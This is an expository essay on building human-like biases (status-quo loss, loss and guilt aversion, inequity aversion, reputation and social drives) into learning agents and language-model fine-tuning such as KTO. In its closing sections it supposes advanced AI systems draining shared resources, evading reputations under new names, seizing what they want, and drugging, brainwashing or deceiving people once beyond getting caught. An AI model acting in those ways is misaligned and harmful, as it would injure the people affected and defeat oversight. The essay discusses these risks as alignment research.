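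The condition about harm matters most. In the table above, the imagined rounds encourage the agent to keep its last move in two cases and to drop it in the other two. An agent that simply preferred to repeat its last move would stick to mutual defection as readily as to mutual cooperation. Since independent learners drift towards defection early in training, it might well get stuck there.

People do not reliably make this exception for harmful states. Xiao and colleagues cite a survey of about 1,500 American electricity customers in which roughly 60 percent preferred their existing service, regardless of how reliable it was. They also note that people sometimes keep the status quo even when an alternative would be better for them. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, the least popular options gained the most from being the status quo, whereas SQLoss gives the smallest boost to the outcomes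 with the lowest rewards.

The evidence linking the human bias to cooperation is also weak. Badjatiya and colleagues (2022) say that several ideas in psychology attribute people's success in social dilemmas to status-quo bias, citing Samuelson and Zeckhauser among others. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied individuals choosing investments, jobs, offices and health plans. None of their experiments involved a social dilemma or tested whether people more attached to the status quo cooperate more.

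SQLoss is better understood as a learning rule that gives extra weight to the most recent outcome. This weighting may help agents cooperate, whether or not people cooperate for the same reason. Calling the rule status-quo bias suggests that evidence from human behaviour supports it, but the cited experiments do not provide that evidence.

### Inertia and what it can guarantee

Game theorists have studied a purer form of attachment to the last choice, which they call inertia. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads each round, and each prefers to have a road to themselves. If they start on the same road and both switch, they meet again on the other one, and this could continue forever. Now suppose each driver stays put with probability 0.3 even when switching looks better. In any round they start on the same road, the chance that exactly one of them moves is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent,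 and after that neither has a reason to change. The chance that they are still together after ten rounds is about 0.4 percent.

Jason Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma proved a much more general result in 2009. They showed that players who respond to the whole group's past behaviour, but with some random reluctance to change, eventually settle at a Nash equilibrium in a broad class of games that includes many traffic problems. The evidence for SQLoss, by contrast, is experimental.

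The guarantee covers stability, but a stable outcome may be a bad one. This kind of inertia does not remove the incentive to defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so it would lead players to mutual defection, the only equilibrium, and keep them there. In the Braess game above, it could lead them to settle at the equilibrium where everyone takes the shortcut. Inertia helps when players have compatible aims but keep getting in one another's way.

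Unlike inertia, SQLoss takes account of how well the last round went. It also affects what the agent learns, while inertia is part of a player's rule for choosing its next move. A convergence proof for inertia therefore does not apply to SQLoss, and a designer who wanted the guarantee would have to accept whatever equilibrium results.

### Later work

No one appears to have independently replicated the SQLoss experiments or built a method directly on them. The comparisons also predate newer opponent-aware methods such as LOQA, so it is unclear whether SQLoss would still have an advantage.

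*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) combines a learning rule related to win-stay, lose-shift with reward sharing, so that each agent comes to optimize partly for the others' rewards. Outcomes improved for each agent and for the group in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a traffic network with Braess's paradox and several larger games. Because sharing rewards changes the agents' objectives, this result does not show what the learning rule would do on its own.

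*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) also adds a term to the policy gradient, for a task in which agents have to leave a key behind for others to use. Several leading algorithms failed at the task. Independent agents could learn it when they received a record of past actions, and the extra term made their success more consistent from run to run. The term is derived mathematically from how one agent's behaviour affects the collective reward, and involves no human bias. SQLoss agents also see the moves from the previous round. Without such a record, an agent could not base its next move on what its partner had just done.

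## Loss aversion and guilt aversion

The status-quo loss compares an agent's last reward with what it usually gets. Loss aversion and guilt aversion also compare outcomes with an expectation, and economists have studied both for much longer. Loss-averse people dislike falling short of their own reference point more than they enjoy exceeding it, while guilt aversion is a dislike of giving someone less than that person expected.

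### What a loss costs

Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people choose between gambles. In the 1992 version, a person compares an outcome z with a reference point z_0, such as what they already have or what they expected to get. The value of the outcome to them is

v(z) = (z − z_0)^0.88 when z is at least z_0

v(z) = −2.25 (z_0 − z)^0.88 when z is below z_0

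The loss weight of 2.25 and the exponent of 0.88 were the medians in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before.

A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. A fair coin toss to win or lose $100 therefore has an average value of −36, so the person refuses it. They would want a possible gain of about $251 to risk losing $100 on the toss. Moving the reference point can turn the same money from a gain into a loss. A worker who gets a $400 bonus values it at 57.5 if they expected $300 and at −129.5 if they expected $500.

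These calculations leave out the other half of prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and give rare events too much weight. With the usual parameter values, a 1 percent chance of winning gets a weight of 5.5 percent.

Most later estimates of the loss weight are below 2.25. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles, Alexander Brown and colleagues found an average of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval of 1.82 to 2.10. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reanalyzed the raw choices from a smaller set of gambling experiments and estimated 1.31 (1.10 to 1.53). With the exponent unchanged, the possible gain that would justify risking $100 falls to about $214 using the first estimate and $136 using the second.

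Researchers also disagree about how general loss aversion is. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that losses do not outweigh gains as a rule, and that much of the supposed evidence, including status-quo bias, has other explanations. Walasek and Stewart had already shown that people looked loss-averse when the gains on offer ranged more widely than the losses, but that the effect vanished or reversed when the experimenters changed the ranges. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues, however, found loss aversion in five samples totaling more than 17,000 people, though it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject of the choice. Because the measured loss weight varies with the experiment and the people in it, designers have no single human value to copy.

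### Loss-averse players in social dilemmas

Loss aversion alone cannot produce cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The value function always rises with the agent's own payoff, wherever the reference point lies, so defecting remains the better reply whatever the other player does. Inequity aversion can change the best reply because the agent's utility also depends on the other player's payoff.

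Loss aversion can make cooperation harder in a Stag Hunt. With the payoffs from the first section, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets nothing while its partner gets 3. Cooperating therefore earns one point more than defecting if the partner cooperates and one point less if the partner defects, so an own-payoff maximiser cooperates if it puts the probability of its partner cooperating at 50 percent or more. Suppose the agent instead has a loss weight of 2.25, an exponent of 1 and a reference point anywhere between 1 and 3. The extra point then counts as a gain and the missing point as a loss, which raises the required probability to 69 percent.

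A learning agent can apply prospect theory to each reward separately or to the total return, and the results can differ. Suppose it earns 10 points and then loses 6, with a reference point of zero. The two rewards add up to −3.3 when valued separately, but are worth 3.4 when valued as a total of 4 points. In 2016 Prashanth L. A. and colleagues proposed training agents to maximise the prospect-theory value of the whole return. Another option is to let the agent learn ordinary estimates of its payoffs and apply prospect theory only when it chooses an action, which puts the bias in the action rule instead of the objective.

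Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, took the second option. They modelled people as prospect-theory players and AI systems as own-payoff maximisers, and matched them against one another in seven two-player games, with 50,000 rounds per match. The prospect-theory players measured gains and losses against a running average of their own payoffs, against the payoff they expected, or against a running average of their opponent's payoffs.

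In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the first section, nearly every pairing ended in mutual defection. Prospect-theory learners deviated from this pattern in two settings, cooperating about 10 percent of the time in one of them, and Waldner and colleagues could not explain why.

The Stag Hunt results look better for the bias. When the players had no memory of earlier rounds, pairs of own-payoff maximisers reached the safe but worse outcome, while most pairs with a prospect-theory player reached the better one. But prospect theory changed the learners' actions in at most about 0.4 percent of cases in that version of the game. The prospect-theory learners also kept a running estimate of what their opponent would do, which the own-payoff learners did not, and this may have affected the results more than the difference in preferences.

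Some of the prospect-theory players did not learn. They knew the payoffs and chose the action that would be best for them if the opponent made its best reply. An own-payoff maximiser following that rule would make the same choices, because prospect-theory value always rises with payoff. The rule works well in Stag Hunt, but in Chicken both players drive straight on, each expecting the other to swerve, and each gets −10 in every round.

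Prospect theory altered choices more often in other games, by more than 7 percent in some Chicken matches and by nearly half in a lopsided version of Matching Pennies. But these changes often had little effect on payoffs, and Waldner and colleagues drew no general conclusion about which kind of player had the advantage.

### Risk aversion and computable equilibria

Risk aversion, a preference for a more certain outcome over a gamble with the same average, is simpler than loss aversion because it needs no reference point. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but no known method finds one quickly in all finite games, even when there are only two players. In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) used risk aversion to study this problem rather than cooperation, asking whether equilibria would be easier to find if agents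 had human limitations.

Their agents are risk-averse about what other players will do. Each agent imagines an adversary that shifts the opponents' mix of moves against it, but pays a penalty for straying from the mix they really play. With one common penalty, the agent values an uncertain payoff X at

−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τX)]

where a larger τ (tau) means more risk aversion. In the Stag Hunt above, against a partner equally likely to do either, cooperating and defecting both average 2 points. At τ = 1, the agent values cooperating at 0.67 and defecting at 1.57, because a defector's payoff varies only between 1 and 3. Like loss aversion, risk aversion makes the agent slower to trust.

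The agents also have bounded rationality, which here means that they choose better moves more often than worse ones but never choose perfectly. A setting ε (epsilon) controls how error-prone each one is. For two players, the equilibrium becomes easy to compute when

ε_1 ε_2 ≥ ξ_1 ξ_2

where each ξ (xi) depends on the form of a player's risk aversion and on the model of errors. With the risk measure above and one of the error models that Mazumdar and colleagues consider, this works out as ε_1 ε_2 τ_1 τ_2 ≥ 1. Two players with ε at 0.5 would each need a τ of at least 2.

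The condition does not involve the payoffs, so a designer can choose the settings before knowing what game the agents will play. Standard learning algorithms then lead to the equilibrium if each player also simulates its imagined adversary. Neither trait alone is enough for this general guarantee.

Mazumdar and colleagues tested whether such equilibria resemble human behaviour, and found settings that matched people's average play to within 1 percent in 13 laboratory games. This is weak evidence, because each game has two players with two moves, so average play amounts to two numbers, and the researchers could adjust four settings to fit them. A close match also doesn't show that the equilibrium is a good one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting stays the better move under any of these risk measures, so the agents would mostly defect, cooperating only by error.

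### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Prospect theory is more widely used in training language models, where it models the person who reads the output. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on pairs of responses, each pair labelled with the response people preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can train on unpaired responses labelled only as desirable or undesirable, much like a thumbs up or down.

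The method starts from a frozen copy of the model, π_ref, and measures how much more likely the model in training, π_θ, has become to give response y to prompt x:

r(x, y) = log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

It compares this with a reference point z_0, the average of r over the responses the model itself would now give. In technical terms, z_0 is the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how far training has moved one from the other. The value of a response is then

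v = λ_D σ(β (r − z_0)) if the response is desirable

v = λ_U σ(β (z_0 − r)) if it is undesirable

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It replaces the 1992 formula, which caused numerical problems in training. The setting β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U weight the two kinds of response. Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D or λ_U depending on the kind of response.

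Suppose β is 0.1, z_0 is 2 and both weights are 1. The model has become about 148 times as likely to give a certain response, so r is 5. If the response is desirable, its value is 0.57 and it adds 0.43 to the quantity that training minimises. If it is undesirable, its value is 0.43 and it adds 0.57. Making the model more likely to give desirable responses does not help if z_0 rises as fast as r, so the model has to learn what distinguishes desirable responses from undesirable ones.

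Calculating z_0 exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same small batch. They set any negative estimate to zero.

To see which parts of the method matter, the researchers changed one part at a time while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

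| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both weights 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that only flattens for gains | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable responses at twice the weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable responses at twice the weight | 43.0 | 45.3 |

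The reference point and the S-shaped curve helped, but loss aversion did not. Giving undesirable responses twice the weight of desirable ones, close to the human average in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, cut the score on BIG-Bench Hard by 22 points but made little difference on tests of general knowledge and programming. By default, KTO weights gains and losses equally. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues usually advise giving desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. They suggest giving undesirable responses more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more.

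The curve may work for reasons that have little to do with psychology. A response influences training most when r is near z_0 and hardly at all when r is far above or below it. A mislabelled response may be very hard for the model to fit, in which case it has little effect on KTO training. The drawback is that hard but correct examples can also have little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues doubt that people judge text by the same value function they apply to gambles for money.

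KTO models the human who judges the output, and it is not meant to make the agent prosocial. Its objective does not include anyone's payoff, and its gains and losses are changes in the probability of a response. When people disagree about which of two responses is better, equal weights favour the majority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

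KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, it still beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 percent of the desirable examples. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes KTO as widely used. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to a specialised translation task in which bad examples may be noisy or lack a matching good one. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports better results than KTO on a standard set of conversations, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, treats KTO as one of several alternatives that have not made older methods obsolete.

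### Guilt as a broken expectation

Guilt aversion brings another person's expectations into the agent's own objective. In the simplest version of the model that Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg published in 2007, player i's utility is

U_i = x_i − θ max(e_j − x_j, 0)

where x_i and x_j are the two players' payoffs, e_j is what player i believes the other expected to get, and θ (theta) is i's sensitivity to guilt. Some papers also use "guilt" for the dislike of being ahead, but the two can disagree. The table compares them for an agent with a weight of 0.6 on each.

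| Agent gets | Partner gets | Partner expected | Penalty for guilt | Penalty for being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 1.2 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent has much more than its partner but has disappointed nobody. In the second, it has disappointed its partner, even though the partner has more. A guilt-averse agent therefore treats people with low expectations worse than people with high expectations, and a partner can gain by appearing to expect more.

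In the Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt can make cooperation the best reply, but only if the agent believes its partner expects a high enough payoff. A partner who cooperates and expects cooperation in return expects a payoff of −1. Defecting leaves that partner with −3, two points less than expected, so an agent with θ of at least 0.5 cooperates. If the partner cooperates but expects the agent to defect, the agent can defect without guilt. With θ of at least 1, the agent cooperates even with a defector, as long as it believes the defector expects at least −1.

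### Guilt-averse learners in the Stag Hunt

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues built agents that learn with this penalty (*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Such an agent needs a theory of mind, a model of what others think. It estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. It then uses both estimates to calculate the payoff the partner expects.

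In one Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 40 points each, two defectors get 20 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 30 and the cooperator gets nothing. Without guilt aversion, an agent facing a defector gets 20 points more by defecting than by cooperating. But if the agent believes its partner expects 25 points, defecting leaves the partner 5 points short of that. If θ, the weight the agent puts on guilt, is above 4, the agent prefers to cooperate, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

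Guilt aversion depends on optimistic expectations to produce cooperation. Two agents used to defecting will each expect 20 and get 20, so neither feels guilt, however large the guilt weight θ is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such agents have to come to expect more during training. In the experiment, they set θ to 200, so that guilt over a shortfall of just over a tenth of a point outweighed the 20 points at stake. Guilt-averse agents that updated their estimate of what their partner expected learned to cooperate more reliably than those that did not, especially when both agents started out unlikely to cooperate.

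The same ordering appeared on a four-by-four grid, where two agents could catch a moving stag together or a hare alone. Guilt-averse and inequity-averse agents did about equally well when they started near the stag. When they started near the hares, the guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster, and those with the full theory of mind were fastest. Agents that maximised only their own payoff did not learn to cooperate from either starting position.

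In a larger game, two agents could collect small treasures alone or attack a dangerous beast together for a much bigger reward. Adding guilt and theory of mind to an existing exploration method helped the agents learn the joint attack sooner, and it also helped a team of four.

Nguyen and colleagues made the task easier by telling every agent, at the end of each episode, whether the others had cooperated. All of their games were also forms of Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without guilt. The experiments therefore show guilt helping agents reach a good equilibrium, which is a smaller achievement than getting them to give up a gain from defecting.

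### A guilt weight from human data

A θ of 200 is a designer's choice and is unrelated to how guilty people feel. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (August 2026), Mehta and Shah tried to derive the weight from human data instead. They used public data from an experiment in which 40 participants lay in a brain scanner and chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Sometimes the choice affected only the participant, sometimes it affected a partner as well, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few trials, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

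Mehta and Shah call their weight neurally calibrated, but they calculated it from the happiness ratings alone, without the brain scans that an earlier analysis had used to link this kind of guilt to the left anterior insula. The weight is how much more a participant's happiness dropped after a partner's bad result when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. It came to 1.118 points with a standard error of 7.39, which gives a 95 percent interval from about −13 to 16, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

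Another problem is that the weight depends on the scale used to measure happiness. Mehta and Shah multiplied a shortfall in payoff by a difference of 1.118 happiness points. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11.

They used the weight in a game called Social Lottery, in which two agents take turns choosing between a safe payment and a lottery for both. If the agent whose turn it is picks the lottery and its partner gets less than the lottery's average prize, the agent loses the shortfall times the weight. Suppose the safe payment is 10 and the lottery pays 0 or 30 with equal chance, drawn separately for each agent. Half the time the partner gets 0, which is 15 below the average, so at a weight of 1.118 the expected penalty is 8.4. That cuts the lottery's value to the agent from 15 to 6.6, so it chooses the safe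 payment. At a weight of 0.5, it would choose the lottery.

This idea of guilt is looser than Battigalli and Dufwenberg's because the agent never estimates what its partner expects. A partner who expected the safe 10 would receive 10 points less than expected, not 15.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
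| 1.118 (from the human data) | 45.9% | 18.4 |
| Human participants choosing for two | 48.4% | – |

The agents with the human-derived weight behaved most like people. But Mehta and Shah tried only four weights and trained each pair of agents once, so the difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance. The trend in the table suggests that a slightly higher weight, not derived from human data, might have matched people better. Without guilt, the agents had reason to avoid the lottery only when the safe payment was larger than the lottery's average prize, whereas people often turn down gambles that pay more on average than the safe option, even when nobody else is affected. A weight that reproduces all of people's caution may therefore reflect their risk aversion or loss aversion as well as their guilt aversion.

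## The case for giving agents biased objectives

The work on inequity aversion and the work on the status-quo loss start from roughly the same argument, which has four premises:

1. Agents that maximise only their own payoff do badly in social dilemmas.
2. People do better.
3. People do better because of biases such as inequity aversion and attachment to the status quo.
4. The same biases would have the same effect in artificial agents.

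### Cooperation without a bias

Self-interested players can cooperate if they meet repeatedly with no known last round and care enough about later payoffs. Under game theory's folk theorem, roughly, any outcome can then be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the other players could limit them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a player can always secure −2 by defecting, so mutual cooperation, which gives each player −1, qualifies. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then defect forever. A defector gets 0 once and −2 in every later round, a discounted average of −2γ. Cooperating is at least as good if γ is 0.5 or more, far below the 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used.

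The theorem does not explain how learners would find a good equilibrium. In the experiments, independent learners did not find one, but LOLA agents, which anticipate how their partners will learn, came close. The experiments therefore support the narrower premise that selfish agents do badly when they treat one another as part of the environment. In a one-shot dilemma, however, a better learning method would only help selfish agents learn to defect faster.

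### What makes human groups cooperate

In one of the few experiments that compare people and agents in the same game, 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) first reported it in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, and Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) discussed it again in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. In some rounds each player had a different colour, and the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous rounds all the other players looked alike, and people could see only their own contribution. Groups cleaned and earned significantly more when players could identify one another, and contributed little when they could not. So people do better than selfish agents in some conditions, but not in all.

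Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that inequity aversion cannot explain this result because it depends on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them. This holds for agents that receive everyone's rewards as data. But a person who dislikes being ahead has to see who is behind, and anonymity made that harder too, so the experiment is weaker evidence against inequity aversion than it first appears.

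The rival explanation is reputation. The researchers trained 120 agents with an added reward for keeping up with the group's average contribution:

r_i = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group average. Each agent's α lay between 2.4 and 3.0 and its β between 0.16 and 0.20. The formula has the same form as Fehr and Schmidt's but compares work instead of payoffs. At the midpoints of these ranges, an agent that cleans two units less than average loses 5.4 points, while one that cleans two units more loses 0.36. Agents that clean less usually eat more, so the heavy penalty tends to fall on those that would be ahead under Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

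These agents, like the people, cooperated much more when they were identifiable. But the researchers partly built this result into the experiment, because in the anonymous condition they corrupted the information about contributions that the added reward depends on. The effect was also much larger in the agents than in people. Based on the reported test statistics, identifiability accounted for roughly 87 percent of the relevant variation in collective return among the agents, compared with 22 percent among the human groups.

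Turn-taking is better evidence for the model, because the reward has no term for it. Both people and agents took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and groups with more consistent turn-taking earned more. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than territories. A cleaner walking back to the orchard is a reliable sign that apples will soon run short, whereas five agents exploring at random will rarely stay in separate patches long enough to discover that territories work.

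The researchers do not claim that reputation is what makes people cooperate, or that no other model would fit. Concern for reputation also need not be a bias, because an agent that maximises only its own payoff would also want a good reputation if it led others to treat it better later.

Institutions could also explain why people cooperate. Many communities that share fisheries or irrigation systems have rules, and Hughes, Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that fishery rules more often govern where, when and how people fish than how much they catch. A selfish fisher would follow a rota if the neighbours enforced it. But the neighbours lose time and goodwill by enforcing it, and inequity aversion may help explain why they do so anyway. It is probably one of several causes of human cooperation. The case for status-quo bias is even weaker, because the experiments cited for it did not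 involve social dilemmas.

### Preferences that change what others do

Even if biases explain only part of human cooperation, they could be useful to an agent. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as anger and guilt can act as commitments. In an ultimatum game with ten coins, a selfish proposer offers one coin if it knows that the responder will accept anything. It offers four if it knows that the responder has an α of 1 and will refuse fewer than four. Refusing would cost the responder money, but the responder rarely has to refuse.

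This benefit depends on proposers recognising who will refuse. If they cannot, responders who refuse low offers never earn more than selfish ones. Suppose a share q of responders refuse fewer than four coins and the rest accept one. Offering four leaves the proposer with six coins for certain, while offering one leaves it with nine with probability 1 − q. Proposers therefore offer four when q is above one third, and all responders benefit equally. When q is below one third, proposers offer one, which selfish responders accept and the others refuse, leaving them with nothing.

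The same arithmetic applies if selfish responders can pretend to be the kind that refuses, because proposers then stop believing the signs. Frank answered that people find it hard to fake the outward signs of emotion. A developer can publish an agent's reward function, which no one can do for a person. But the reward function does not reveal exactly what the agent learned, and the developer could deploy a different agent the next day.

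Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel generalised the argument in 2007. They showed that in almost every game, distorting a player's objective to some degree, in almost any kind of way, raises its real payoff when others can observe its preferences. Selection for high payoffs would therefore not produce payoff maximisers. They also found that payoff maximisers need not prevail when others observe preferences imperfectly.

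However, the profitable bias may be a spiteful one. Suppose two firms with no costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both maximise profit, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm visibly cares only about the gap between its profit and its rival's. It produces 6, the rival cuts back to 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The spiteful firm gains 2, but the firms' combined profit falls from 32 to 27, so a commitment that benefits the agent making it does not necessarily benefit the group.

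### Rewards that make learning easier

A biased objective can also help an agent learn. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguished the goal that a designer cares about from the reward on which the agent trains. If J(h) is the designer's score for an agent's whole history h, the best training reward is

r* = argmax_r E[ J(h) | the agent learns from r ]

where the average covers all the environments the agent might face. An agent with unlimited foresight and computing power would do best if its reward were simply the designer's goal. A limited agent might not. In one of their simulations, the designer's score depended only on whether the agent was hungry, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The best training reward also valued not being thirsty. In 2010 Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed that a suitable reward could compensate for particular limitations,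 such as planning only a few steps ahead.

Suppose an agent alone in an orchard plans only ten steps ahead. Eating the last apple in a patch gives it 1 point now but prevents three apples from growing after those ten steps. If the agent is rewarded only for apples, it eats the last one. If the designer subtracts 1.5 points for eating it, the agent leaves it and eventually gets three apples instead of one. Inequity aversion may help in a similar way, by making credit assignment easier.

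This reasoning is not specific to human traits, because a designer could search for whatever reward works best. The advantage should also shrink as agents learn and plan better.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues see their reputation reward largely as a learning aid that nudges the group to discover cleaning, because by the end of training it was very small compared with the reward from apples. But a penalty can also be small because it deters agents from shirking, so they rarely incur it. A researcher could test this by removing the added reward and continuing training. If the agents then stopped cleaning, they had needed the penalty as a lasting incentive.

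Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described an added reward in 1999 that can guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, a dirty river has a potential of 0 and a clean one a potential of 10. Cleaning the river earns the agent 9 points. If the river stays clean for one more step, the agent loses 1 point, and when it becomes dirty again the agent loses 10. After discounting, these come to 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0. Over an endless run the additions always total −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state, so they cannot make one policy better than another.

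Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based reward shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when there are several agents, but can affect which equilibrium they reach. It can help two agents find the better outcome in Stag Hunt, but it cannot make cooperation an equilibrium in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Inequity aversion can do so because its penalties, unlike the shaping rewards, do not cancel out. The designer therefore has to choose between helping an agent pursue its existing goal and changing that goal.

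### Simpler ways to change the goal

A designer can change an agent's goal without copying a human bias. Common rewards and plain benevolence have also raised group returns in these games, though those returns were sometimes divided very unequally among the agents.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tried making one agent's well-being depend partly on another's. Their agents try to keep their energy at a healthy level, as animals do. An agent's drive, D, measures how far its energy is from that level, and it earns reward by reducing D. In the simplest game, one agent, the Possessor, has food and decides at each step whether to eat or to pass the food to a Partner that cannot get any itself. To couple the two, the researchers set the Possessor's drive to

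D = D_possessor + 0.5 D_partner

so that the Partner's hunger counts half as much as its own. Without this coupling the Possessor rarely passed food, even when it could observe the Partner's energy. With coupling alone it passed food often but indiscriminately. When it could also observe the Partner's energy, it passed food more often at the times the Partner needed it.

In a second game, the Possessor had to carry the food along a row of squares. It also had to infer the Partner's energy from an outward expression, using what it had learned about the link between its own energy and expression. Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the Possessor used this information without coupling, and for 2,600 to 2,800 steps when coupling was added. The method relies on the two agents expressing the same state in the same way, which an AI system and a person would not do.

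The Partner took no actions in these two games, so the games do not show what would happen if it exploited the Possessor's help. The weight of 0.5 is also too low for some dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player that counts its partner's payoff at half its own is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, because both are worth −1.5 against a cooperator and −3 against a defector.

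Inequity aversion is harder to exploit than this kind of concern for others, but more sensitive to errors about who is ahead.

### Speed, numbers and power

Inequity aversion has carried over to artificial agents in some games but not in others. Advanced AI systems could differ from people much more than the small simulated agents in these experiments do.

Speed is one such difference. People can often notice a neighbour taking too much and object before the damage is serious. A program that acted a thousand times faster could empty a shared resource before anyone checked it.

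The number of agents also matters. Suppose one person shares a resource with 1,000 copies of an inequity-averse agent. Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages over everyone a copy is compared with, so its lead over the person has a weight of only β/1,000. If the copies were equal to one another, being far ahead of the person would barely reduce each copy's utility. Agents that could return under new names would also escape their reputations, much like the players in the anonymous rounds of Cleanup.

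Differences in power weaken both the commitment argument and the folk theorem. Refusing an unfair offer helps only if the proposer needs the responder's agreement, and a threat to stop cooperating deters only an agent that would suffer if others carried it out. Refusals and threats would do little to restrain a system that could take what it wanted.

### Byrnes's proposal to copy human social drives

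Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, has made a proposal for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical system that learns much as the human brain does. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The steering subsystem supplies innate drives, which act as the brain's reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this account a remarkable synthesis.

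Byrnes proposes working out how the drives behind human social and moral intuitions work, editing them, and installing them in an AGI (*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, last revised in January 2026). In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that these drives seem to prove that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless.

Byrnes describes four of the drives in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend does. Approval Reward makes them feel good when a friend thinks well of them, and over time it leads to pride in living up to certain standards. The other two apply to enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights.

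He would keep sympathy and the desire for approval and leave out the other two, perhaps by making the AGI regard everyone as a friend. The AGI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He also wants to avoid teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking. Status-seeking may be difficult to avoid because, by his account, the desire for approval can lead to it.

Byrnes thinks that separate circuits produce compassion and spite, so designers could strengthen one and weaken the other. But in the revised *Intro* he expects side effects. One, suggested in the July essay, is that an AGI lacking a major human emotion might be worse at simulating what people feel, so it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

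The two drives Byrnes would keep, sympathy and Approval Reward, are meant to balance each other. Sympathy alone might lead a powerful AGI to keep everyone drugged and happy against their will. Approval Reward could make the AGI care about people's preferences and social norms, but might also lead it to brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes considers whether people are honest mainly because they might get caught, since a vastly more powerful AGI would then lack that reason to be honest. He concludes that pride in one's own virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but only under certain conditions.

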